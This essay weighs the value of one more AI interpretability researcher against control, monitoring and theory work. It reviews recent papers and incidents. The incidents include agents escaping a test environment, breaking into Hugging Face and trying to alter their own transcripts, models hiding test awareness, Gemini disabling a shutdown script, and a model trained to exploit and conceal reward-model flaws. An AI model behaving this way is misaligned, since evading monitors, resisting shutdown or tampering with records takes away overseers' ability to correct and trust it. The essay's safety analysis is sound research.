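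Behavioural experiments can replace more of the work on how training shapes models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise ways to train ten faults, including deception and flattery, out of a model. The agents trained the model for about half an hour at a time and kept improving its scores on published safety tests. Their best methods also reduced the faults in a test they hadn't used and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, given up to eight hours each, did worse. But all ten faults already had tests. Researchers couldn't use this approach to measure progress on a fault that no one had thought to test for, and looking inside the model might help them notice it.

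Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposed a more ambitious substitute for interpretability, which is to train one AI on a large number of experiments on another until it can answer questions such as whether the second model has an aim it wouldn't disclose. This is still a plan, but if it worked, it would compete with interpretability on nearly every route in the table.

Regulators can already use evidence that doesn't come from inside models. In 2025, Amodei himself thought it was too early to make companies scan their models, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He recommended making them disclose their safety practices instead. A control researcher commenting on Nanda's 2025 post doubted that anyone could convince others that a model was deceptive without catching it in the act. A log of a model breaking into a company's server needs much less explanation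 than a probe score, which means little to a legislator who has to trust the person explaining it.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team now bases its case for interpretability on safety work that companies are already doing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but had moved towards research that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's main reasons are that models may be writing down less of their thinking and that companies increasingly need to explain why a model misbehaved.

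The first reason is that the case for trusting a model's chain of thought, the easiest substitute for monitoring its internals, has weakened. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Written reasoning is easier to trust when a model can't solve the problem without it, and fewer problems are now that hard.

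Both findings suggest that the chain of thought is becoming less useful for monitoring, but neither shows that it has stopped being useful. GPT-6 Astra could be less monitorable than its predecessor and still write down nearly everything a monitor needs. Solving a problem silently makes it possible to plan something harmful silently, but the two are different. The concern Lindsey describes, that monitoring "will degrade", is a forecast. The team has an interest in reaching this conclusion, but presumably believes it, since it changed its own long-term programme as a result.

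An incident from July 2026 supports both sides. AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the company's current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The system wasn't running at the time. Switching on this black-box monitor, which needed no new interpretability research, would have been the most useful change in this case.

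The investigation also relied on black-box evidence. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had researched ways to fake, edit or delete these transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small-scale faking in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts. According to Henry, the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear nowhere in METR's 91 pages or OpenAI's 51.

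Investigators therefore reconstructed a serious incident without interpretability, which counts against calling it necessary. But they had to trust a record that the agents had tried to alter, and activations would have been a useful check on it. They could neither examine the main model's activations nor rerun it in slightly different situations, which is the best behavioural alternative, because METR had no access to it. OpenAI had told METR that the model was experimental and unavailable even to OpenAI's own researchers. Hiring more interpretability researchers wouldn't have given METR access. Henry also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with long tasks of this kind.

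The case for interpretability is stronger when investigators know what a model did and want to know why. Lindsey writes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Suppose a model breaks into a real company's server during a security test. If the model mistook the server for part of the exercise, the developer should repair the test environment. If the model knew the server was real, the developer should also change how it trains the model. The log of the model's actions could be the same in both cases, and its written reasoning might not mention whether it knew the server was real.

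Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a mistake in an outside company's test environment connected the models to the internet. In a fourth incident, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, which the model used to take unauthorised actions. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both faults in documents published with earlier models, but this evidently wasn't enough to remove them. If interpretability could show how training produced these faults, it would add something the existing tests had not.

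### From dependence to one more researcher

Even if a route relies heavily on interpretability, one more researcher may add very little to it. For each route, let w be its weight, meaning the chance that the outcome turns on that route. Let g be the amount by which good interpretability tools would raise its chance of success, and c the amount by which one more researcher raises the chance that those tools arrive in time. Then

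value of one more researcher = w₁g₁c₁ + w₂g₂c₂ + …

with one term for each route. People who point out how many plans need interpretability are giving reasons to think that w and g are high. The result depends just as much on c.

Here is an example with four routes and invented numbers. The fourth route restricts what an AI can do, for instance by limiting its internet access, and gains nothing from interpretability.

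| Route | w | Success without tools | Success with tools | g | c | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before release | 0.4 | 10% | 50% | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.00016 |
| Monitoring in use | 0.3 | 20% | 50% | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Learning how training shapes behaviour | 0.2 | 10% | 40% | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |
| Restricting what the AI can do | 0.1 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |

If we multiply each chance of success by its weight and add the results, the chance of a good outcome is 46% with interpretability tools and 15% without them. Two-thirds of the total chance therefore depends on interpretability. One more researcher raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.031 percentage points.

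The same person could work on the fourth route instead. Suppose better methods of restricting an AI would raise that route's chance of success from 30% to 80%, and one more researcher raises the chance of having them in time by 0.01. The value is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01, or five chances in 10,000. The researcher does more good there than in interpretability, even though the route has a tenth of the weight and two-thirds of the total chance depends on interpretability. The tenfold difference in c is realistic if returns are logarithmic and the two kinds of work are equally tractable, since McAleese counted about eleven times as many people in interpretability as in control.

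A laboratory might have a promising way of checking models before release but nobody who can adapt it to its newest model. One suitable person might then raise the chance of having the tool in time by 0.01 instead of 0.001. With the other figures unchanged, the first product becomes 0.0016 and the total 0.00175, which is more than five times the earlier total and three and a half times the value of the alternative. This one vacancy reverses the researcher's choice, although interpretability is exactly as necessary as before.

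Timing can change c just as much. Amodei bet in 2025 that reliable diagnosis would arrive within five to ten years. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive on any day from the start of 2030 to the end of 2034, and one more researcher brings it forward by two days. If the AI systems that most need checking arrive during those five years, the two days raise the chance of having reliable diagnosis in time by about 0.001 (2 out of 1,826), the figure in the table. If those systems arrive in 2027, the two days add nothing, because reliable diagnosis would come too late anyway.

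In this simple model, delaying the dangerous systems by a year would do as much good as adding about 180 researchers. Amodei hoped that chip export controls would give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it to let interpretability catch up. It is doubtful that they would use a lead this way, but anyone who believes interpretability and dangerous systems will arrive at about the same time should compare interpretability research with work on delaying those systems.

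He responds to the worry that interpretability will come too late by saying that progress is "not an all-or-nothing matter", since each advance makes it easier to diagnose models. Partial tools would give c a value above zero even if complete ones came too late. There may also still be time to build complete tools. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), considers most current models fairly well aligned and worries mainly about future ones, which would mean that the models that most need inspecting don't exist yet.

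Automation makes c harder to estimate. If AI agents take over much of interpretability research, a human who joins now may make the tools arrive less than two days sooner, or more than that if the agents need a few people to direct them. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that agents do best where a test can score their work. Interpretability has few agreed tests of whether an explanation is right, so people may remain useful for longer there and in other research that is hard to score, including much of agent foundations.

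### When the tools are unreliable

Plans that depend on interpretability may just assume that it works. In Hubinger's overview, a proposal's success repeatedly depends on what the transparency tools can do. Microscope AI, for example, requires people to distinguish a model that only predicts from one that is pursuing something, and he calls it an open question whether a sensible distinction exists. If planners can assume any tool they like, their plans will depend heavily on it, whether or not anyone can build it. A commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* complained that many proposals from major labs don't make clear which threats they fail to address.

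The planners' reliance on interpretability is still some evidence of its value. Hubinger was looking for ways to prevent a model from acquiring hidden aims, and he kept returning to interpretability tools because good behaviour alone couldn't rule out such aims. This supports a high g but not a high c, and his doubts about catching a deceptive model after training suggest that c is low.

Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. By 2025 he had concluded that neither interpretability nor black-box methods were on track to provide them for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He objected that people reject black-box methods for being fallible but don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Interpretability tools make errors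 even when a model does nothing to evade them, and failing to find deception doesn't prove there is none. He was less sure what future research could achieve, particularly if many capable AI systems did it.

He kept working on interpretability because an unreliable tool can still catch something that the others miss. Suppose a monitor that reads written reasoning misses 20% of dangerous actions, and a probe misses 50%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two together miss

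0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

or 10%, half as many as the monitor alone. If the probe misses every action that the monitor misses, it adds nothing. So a mediocre probe is valuable when it fails for different reasons, which is likely if a model hides its intentions in what it writes without changing how it represents them. As models write down less, the monitor's 20% would rise, and the same probe would catch more of what slipped through.

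The arithmetic also explains Nanda's pessimism about reaching 99.9%. Getting there would take eight such probes on top of the monitor, all failing independently, but eight probes reading the same activations would probably fail together. The argument from layers therefore supports adding a different kind of check before adding another probe. Nanda thought monitoring written reasoning was probably an easier gain than interpretability for early powerful systems. A control researcher replied that powerful systems might reason in a form people can't read, and that control research had generally assumed this and relied on limits to what the AI can do.

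However many behavioural tests researchers run, they can't distinguish two models that answer every test identically. One commenter on Nanda's post argued that some threats therefore require access to a model's internals. If so, the order of discoveries matters, because researchers could learn how to build powerful AI before they learn how to inspect it. We don't know how often models that answer identically in tests would later behave differently, and Carlsmith's hope for a detailed science of behaviour in effect depends on testers being able to make such cases rare.

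The argument that good outcomes depend on interpretability also supports some researchers' work more than others'. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on problems that matter for safe AI, choosing those where its skills gave it an advantage. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, summed up Nanda's view of the most ambitious version of the field as "probably dead". Lindsey's team made a similar change a year later, although it kept some basic research. These two leading teams now argue that work such as building monitors for unspoken reasoning and helping to explain incidents is urgent. They give much less support to mapping a whole network, and a newcomer who wants to do that would need to explain why it is worth starting after both teams turned to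 other work.

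## What interpretability work has delivered so far

The best evidence of how tractable interpretability is comes from what past increases in effort achieved. An impressive result isn't enough. If a team spends a year building a tool that finds deception in a model, and a colleague finds the same deception in an afternoon by questioning the model, the year added very little. A fairer measure is

gain from a method = result with the method − result with the simplest alternative

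on a task that matters for safety, compared with the extra effort the method took. Someone must also have tried properly to make the simple alternative work. That alternative is often prompting, which means telling the model in writing how to behave. Barez and colleagues report that prompting frequently controls a model better than methods that alter its internals.

### A safety test that stopped working

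Interpretability passed this kind of comparison in 2025, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The company's alignment tests measure how often a model misbehaves when given the opportunity, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team's account of its change of direction, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

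Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic built a steering vector for this recognition and subtracted it from Sonnet 4.5's activations. The model then misbehaved roughly 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions for abstract concepts like this one.

The obvious black-box alternative to steering is to write tests that look more like real use. Such tests are hard to produce with little effort because the model can recognise text written by a language model, and producing them will probably get harder as models improve. Steering therefore gave Anthropic, with very little effort, something it couldn't easily have got another way.

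The 8% is less certain than the fall to 0% that prompted the experiment. A vector meant to represent "this is a test" might also represent something about misbehaviour, and subtracting it could then cause the misbehaviour it seems to reveal. Google DeepMind's team doubts that this happened but thinks it is important to check. Lindsey's team also found several vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so the measured rate depends on the choice of vector. The experiment is a good reason to distrust the 0%, but it gives only a rough estimate of the true rate.

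### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations and how few features they needed. Better designs improved these scores. A perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but nobody knew how useful a small improvement was, if at all. The team later wrote that its first six months taught it little about whether the technique could make any activation readable.

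The team learned more by testing sparse autoencoders on specific tasks. For example, it expected a classifier built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, because readable features should correspond to real concepts and not to accidents of the training examples. Researchers test this by training one classifier on sparse autoencoder features and another on the raw activations, then trying both on a different kind of data. The expected advantage mostly did not appear. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, which means making a model forget something. One outside group found that sparse autoencoders helped detect personal information, but they still did worse than the alternative on English text.

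The technique did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. In a project on why models make things up, researchers came across features that seemed to fire only for people and things the model knew facts about. A probe wouldn't have led them to these features. Steering with them could make the model invent an answer where it would have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question.

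The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for finding things researchers weren't looking for, but that anyone with a specific question should collect examples and train something simpler. After a year of work on the technique, the team moved away from it because it "didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment", which is a judgment about marginal value.

There is also some evidence that interpretability can help remove dangerous knowledge from models. Barez and colleagues describe PISCES, a method that uses a sparse autoencoder to find features linked to a dangerous concept and then edits the model's weights to remove them. Accuracy on the concept fell almost to chance, and the edit was much more precise than those of rival methods. But a model that scores well on unlearning tests may still have the knowledge. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,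 Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that other researchers had modified to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

### Looking for a planted goal

A researcher who finds what looks like a hidden goal in an ordinary model can't check whether the model really has it. Anthropic avoided this problem in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by training a model to have a hidden goal and asking teams who didn't know the goal to investigate the model.

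The model's goal was to exploit mistakes in the reward model, the program that scores its answers during training. Researchers first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly shared. Some were harmless, such as scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate, but others were dangerous, such as scoring answers lower if they advised people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this. An investigator who noticed chocolate in odd places had found a symptom, but to succeed they had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting errors in how it was scored.

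Google DeepMind's team points out a weakness in the exercise. The investigators received a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. A developer investigating a real model is unlikely to find a document that describes the model's hidden goal.

Later researchers repeated the exercise with AI agents as investigators, which showed how much this weakness mattered. The agents succeeded when their sparse autoencoder was trained on the same documents as the model, and failed when it was trained on text that left out the fictitious study. The tool may have helped them search the documents more than interpret the model.

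### Explanations in plain language

The strongest new method of 2026 produces sentences instead of lists of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a short description of it, z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the average value of

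‖h − R(z)‖²

as small as possible, where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. If the second copy can recover the activation from the words alone, the words must hold much of the information that was in it. A score of 0 means that the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation, and a score of 1 means a perfect copy. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be in readable English, and in some early runs they turned into gibberish while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on ordinary text summaries, which gave the descriptions a readable style that they mostly kept through later training.

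An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written in English. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the reply began, as if the model were treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led the team to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. It's hard to think of a question that would have led them to the same idea.

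The descriptions also contain made-up details. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The researchers could check only claims about the text, so claims about what the model was thinking may be more or less accurate.

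They then looked for cases in which Opus 4.6 suspected a test without mentioning it. They produced descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript of the model's answers to 16 evaluations, and counted a transcript if any description referred to being tested. In 10 of the evaluations, they counted more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. In a comparison sample of 50 ordinary coding sessions, they counted two (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure rose when the team steered the model towards believing it was in a test and fell when they steered it away from that belief.

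So the method detects something real, but the percentages don't show how suspicious the model was. On the blackmail test, the descriptions revealed suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, because they covered only 50 points in a reply thousands of words long. A much simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation came from a test. The researchers accept that this might also work, but they prefer their own method, partly because a deceptive model could lie.

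Their rerun of the hidden-goal exercise is the most direct comparison of the new method, sparse autoencoders, and simple search. AI agents with different sets of tools investigated a model with the same planted goal.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of plain-language explanations | Effect of sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the hidden goal, which earlier tools hadn't reliably allowed | No help |
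| All of it | Agents succeeded more often | No help |
| Only the first stage, which held the invented documents | No benefit, since text search alone did well | No reliable help |

The technology site Noqta reports success rates of 12 to 15% for agents with the explanations and under 3% for the baselines. By those figures, agents with the explanations were more than four times as likely to succeed, but they still failed at least 85% of the time.

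The test also favoured the tool because the researchers trained it on a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained it on a later layer, the descriptions mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not the goal behind them. Someone auditing a new model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose. The explanations also didn't help agents find significantly more of the odd habits.

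Results for related tools are weaker. An activation oracle is a model that answers a researcher's questions about an activation, such as whether the model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried building one from their verbaliser, but a simpler training method that used fewer resources often worked as well. Barez and colleagues cite work in which activation oracles gave auditing agents no clear advantage over agents that only studied behaviour. Plain-language explanations therefore deserve more research, particularly on models whose training data investigators can't search, but they haven't made simple methods obsolete.

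### The return to single neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons in a network seemed to mix unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2026, several groups found that neurons may be easier to interpret than such examples suggest.

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. A description is sparse if only a few units matter at a time, which was the main attraction of sparse autoencoders, which have to be trained. The researchers then traced circuits through the neurons directly.

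In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made the argument much more prominent with his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He went back to the image model that had first persuaded many researchers that concepts were tangled. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but ordinary design improvements raised the share to 99 to 100% without changing the model's size or training data. He blames the original tangle on design faults and weak tools. He also estimates that about 90% of neurons in one language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. He calls all this a working hypothesis.

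Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge a neuron by what makes it fire or by the effect it has when it fires. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

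*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how many neurons a model needs. For each word, the researchers kept the most active neurons in every layer, switched off the others, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons (7.8%) raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). However, the researchers tested only one model and left one always-active part of it untouched.

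inneratom-ai then ran a similar test on 23 open models, asking what share of its neurons each must keep if its error may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many for each word. Single neurons may be readable while the number a researcher has to read keeps growing. Even 320 per layer leaves thousands of neurons behind every word in a model with dozens of layers. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the large companies knows whether these results hold for their unpublished designs, though some of the work probably carries over.

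In their second article, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with other methods on practical tasks, which is the more important comparison for safety. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had gone through extra training. Neurons are already part of the model and require no training or labels, so the extra work of training a tool brings no benefit if the tool only matches them.

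These results make it easier to look inside a model, which makes interpretability as a whole more promising. They also reduce the value of having one more person work on improving sparse autoencoders.

### Google DeepMind's turn to practical tasks

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why Google DeepMind's team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Progress towards that goal, including the team's own, had been disappointing. Sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers disabled a component to see what it did, other components could take over its work and obscure the result. Models had also begun to show behaviour that safety researchers could previously only imagine, such as recognising when they were being tested, which gave the team better things to study.

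The team now starts with what it calls a North Star, a goal whose achievement would make advanced AI safer. Most such goals concern future models and can't be tested directly, so the team chooses a proxy task on a current model. If the goal is to stop future models from acting differently when people test them, the proxy might be to suppress Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it is being tested. A proxy is good if success on it would convince the team that it had moved closer to the goal. On a badly chosen test, a lie detector would score well even if it caught a model only when the model wrote "I should lie now" and missed lies told without such a statement.

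Researchers then try the easiest methods first, including black-box ones. The team did this when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down. While working through maths problems, the model learned that it was about to be switched off and sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning instead of examining its activations, and the reasoning suggested that the model was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

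This success is slightly awkward for an interpretability team because nobody needed to look inside the model. The team answers that its skill lies in forming and testing explanations of strange behaviour, using whatever tools that takes. This makes the field's achievements harder to count. If such work is interpretability, the field has delivered more than its white-box tools have, but if it is ordinary behavioural testing, those tools deserve less credit.

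The team claims that one more interpretability researcher would probably do more good by working on safety-relevant proxy tasks than by pursuing full understanding. It expects open-ended basic science to attract too many people because researchers enjoy it. But the team found it "pretty hard to tell" whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded. Most people in the field seemed to prefer curiosity-driven work, but few may have been attempting full reverse-engineering. The recommendation therefore depends much more on the team's view of which work is most useful than on how many people are doing it.

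### The case for full understanding

Four days later, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal defence of the ambitious approach. Gao compares the approach to using a debugger, which shows a program's state at each step. Programmers can instead make the program print messages at various points and guess from those what went wrong, but the messages give only a little information at a time and can mislead. A debugger often reveals that the programmer had been making false assumptions without noticing. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's, and thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

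Gao's evidence of progress comes from sparse circuits. In 2022, researchers traced how a small language model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, and it left other parts of the network unexplained. Gao's team trained models in which most connections are absent. The team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity in these models with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

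The newer circuits also passed a slightly stricter test. To check that a circuit is sufficient, researchers replace all activity outside it with average values and see whether the model still behaves the same way. The 2022 study took its averages from sentences like those in the task, while Gao's team took them from the whole range of training text, which removes more of the outside information that might have been helping the model unnoticed.

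This is a large improvement, but the results aren't directly comparable, because the 2022 team explained an existing model and Gao's team built new ones to be easy to explain. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that the method could be extended to existing models. He also says that neurons and connections chosen at random from the sparse models are much less readable than those in the published circuits. His next aim is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.

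A commenter on Gao's post doubted that the final goal makes sense, because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it in mind. A weaker goal is to be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time, but the commenter argued that a complete answer would still require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere would overturn it. If the goal is only to give more reliable answers than other methods do, the commenter couldn't see how it differed from pragmatic interpretability. The commenter still liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted them to continue.

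Even careful explanations of small networks have needed repeated correction. Barez and colleagues describe how one group explained the algorithm by which small networks learn a type of abstract algebra. A second group argued this account was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both were incomplete. These networks were tiny compared with a commercial language model. But the later groups could find the faults because the earlier explanations were precise enough to test.

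Defenders of ambitious work also worry that a model trained against a safety tool may learn to fool it. Another commenter on Gao's post argued that deeper understanding would help developers correct the cause of a problem and might be harder for a model to evade. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it on a large model.

Both camps want measurable progress but disagree about what to measure. Gao wants increasingly strict tests of whether an explanation is right. He says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so researchers have to use weaker tests and tighten them as methods improve. Google DeepMind's team wants to judge ambitious methods by what they achieve on tasks.

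A 2026 criticism is that judging interpretability research by task performance filters out work that improves understanding. A method can improve a safety score without teaching anyone how the model works, while one that reveals something true about the model may do no better than a simple prompt. Interpretability researchers also do the extra work of studying a model's internals, then compete with people who don't. The critic gives the example of plain-language explanations, which help with audits. Nobody understands the network that writes these explanations, and it may describe thoughts the model never had.

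The pragmatic approach can answer part of this, because a proxy task can test understanding. A researcher who claims to know why a model deceives people could predict the smallest change to the prompt that would make it stop, and then try it. But the deadlines are a problem. The team suggests spending about two weeks exploring an idea before looking for a task that confirms it. It allows longer for some research, such as new network designs, but a newcomer who followed the two-week guideline would probably never have started on sparse circuits.

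Proxy tasks can also favour methods that won't work on future models. One way to extract a secret from a model is to write the opening of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let it continue. This works very well on current models, but a commenter on the Google DeepMind post expects more capable models to detect it, in which case a test on today's models would overrate the method. The commenter suggests training a model to recognise the method and running the comparison again.

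### Busy techniques and empty settings

Within interpretability, improving sparse autoencoders is the area most likely to be crowded. It produced more work in 2025 than any other interpretability agenda. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than simpler methods in several comparisons, and researchers can now use neurons for some of the same tasks without any extra training. Google DeepMind's team was still enthusiastic about using sparse autoencoders to look for signs of scheming, but noted that this wasn't very neglected either.

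In a post on promising research areas, the Google DeepMind team called the interpretability of reasoning models "extremely neglected". Tools that explain one word at a time work poorly on these models. A reasoning model may generate thousands of words before it answers, each chosen partly at random, so a small change early on can send the reasoning in a different direction.

Simple methods have already produced results there. To find out whether a sentence in the model's reasoning matters, researchers can let the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it:

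importance of a sentence = P(right answer | reasoning up to and including it) − P(right answer | reasoning up to just before it)

If the model is right 40% of the time without the sentence and 75% of the time with it, that sentence deserves closer study. The method needs no access to activations and little computing power. Such a basic method was still new in 2025, which is a fair sign that the area had easy work left.

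A technical result can change where people should go. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 people improve sparse autoencoders and 10 study reasoning models. Under logarithmic returns, one more person adds the same to either group if k, the multiplier on returns, is six times as large for sparse autoencoders. If neurons then turn out to provide half of the benefit without any extra work, that k falls by half, and the next person adds twice as much by studying reasoning models. The group sizes haven't changed, and interpretability as a whole may have become more valuable.

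Both of the team's posts are now a year old, and in them the team recommended areas where it was already supervising projects. Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities in a similar direction, so far more people may now be working on reasoning models. A newcomer can check this by reading the last few months of work in an area and looking for the signs below.

| What to look at | Suggests a saturated line of work | Suggests a productive one |
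|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Scores that matter only to people using the technique, such as reconstruction error | Results on a task that people outside the technique care about |
| Comparisons | New versions beat old versions, and nobody tries a prompt or a probe | The method beats a well-tuned simple alternative, or catches cases that it misses |
| Recent findings | Smaller and smaller improvements on familiar examples | Surprises that change what researchers do next |
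| Users | Only the people who build the tool | Auditors or product teams who would miss it |
| First month's work for a newcomer | Another variant of a well-known method | Easy methods on a problem that nobody has tried them on |

No single sign is decisive. Sparse circuits have almost no outside users, and an area can look saturated just before somebody finds a better method, as the study of neurons did for several years. For long-term work of this kind, a more informative sign is whether explanations pass stricter tests than they could two years ago, as Gao's circuits did. The better scores for sparse autoencoders in 2024 were mostly gains on the same measures, and the team that produced some of them couldn't tell how much they mattered.

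## Finding and screening less obvious directions

Anyone who concludes that interpretability doesn't need another researcher still has to say what that person should work on instead. Published lists of neglected areas go out of date quickly, so it helps to know how to make one.

### Where to look

One method is to choose a route to a good outcome, list every step it depends on, and count the people working on each. For example, investigating incidents requires people to record what AI agents did, stop the agents from altering the record, give outsiders access to the record and the model, and use the findings to change later training. After the break-in at Hugging Face, tamper-proof records and access to the main model would probably have helped METR's investigators sooner than a new way of reading activations.

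Abandoned work is another source of candidates, provided people left for some reason other than failure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has given up two programmes. It began an engineering-heavy line of research in 2017, which Nate Soares wrote in 2020 had "largely failed", according to a later MIRI strategy update. In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that it would part with its agent foundations team because Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder, had come to doubt that such work would produce significant results in time. Someone who thinks more time is left may need no other reason to revive agent foundations, but to revive the 2017 programme they would need to know what they would do differently.

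It also helps to ask who would pay for a solution if it worked. Companies will fund a method that makes a chatbot follow instructions, because customers want that. They have much less reason to fund a method that makes an AI turn down access it could have used, or one that makes the companies easier to fine.

Popular fields also have neglected areas, which suit people who already have the field's skills. Shallow Review estimates that in 2025, 100 to 200 people worked on reverse-engineering networks and 50 to 100 on sparse autoencoders and related methods, but only four on comparing how networks and human brains learn. It estimates that 1 to 10 worked on heuristic explanations, a theoretical agenda for explaining a network precisely enough to predict when a rare input will cause extreme behaviour. An interpretability researcher with strong mathematics could move to heuristic explanations without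 starting again.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the theory of what agents are and how they decide. It draws on decision theory, game theory and the study of reasoning with limited time and memory. A typical question is whether any system that can achieve a wide range of goals must contain a model of the world. If someone proves that it must, people inspecting such an AI will know there is a world model to find.

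Critch illustrates why safety might need theory of this kind. Suppose people carry out some AI operation a million times, and any one of them could cause a catastrophe. To be just 55% sure that none does, they need an average level of confidence p in each operation such that

p^1,000,000 = 0.55, so p ≈ 0.9999994

That allows about six failures in ten million. A rate that low is very hard to establish by testing, especially if conditions change afterwards. A proof could in principle cover every case, but only for agents that meet its assumptions, and it is often unclear whether a large language model does.

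Critch thought the field did little to help existential safety directly. But he gave it 8 out of 10 for educational value, the highest score among his ten areas, because it does the most to expose faulty assumptions behind other safety work. He recommended applying its results to areas such as interpretability and accountability, but was much less sure that using them to speed up AI in general would be good.

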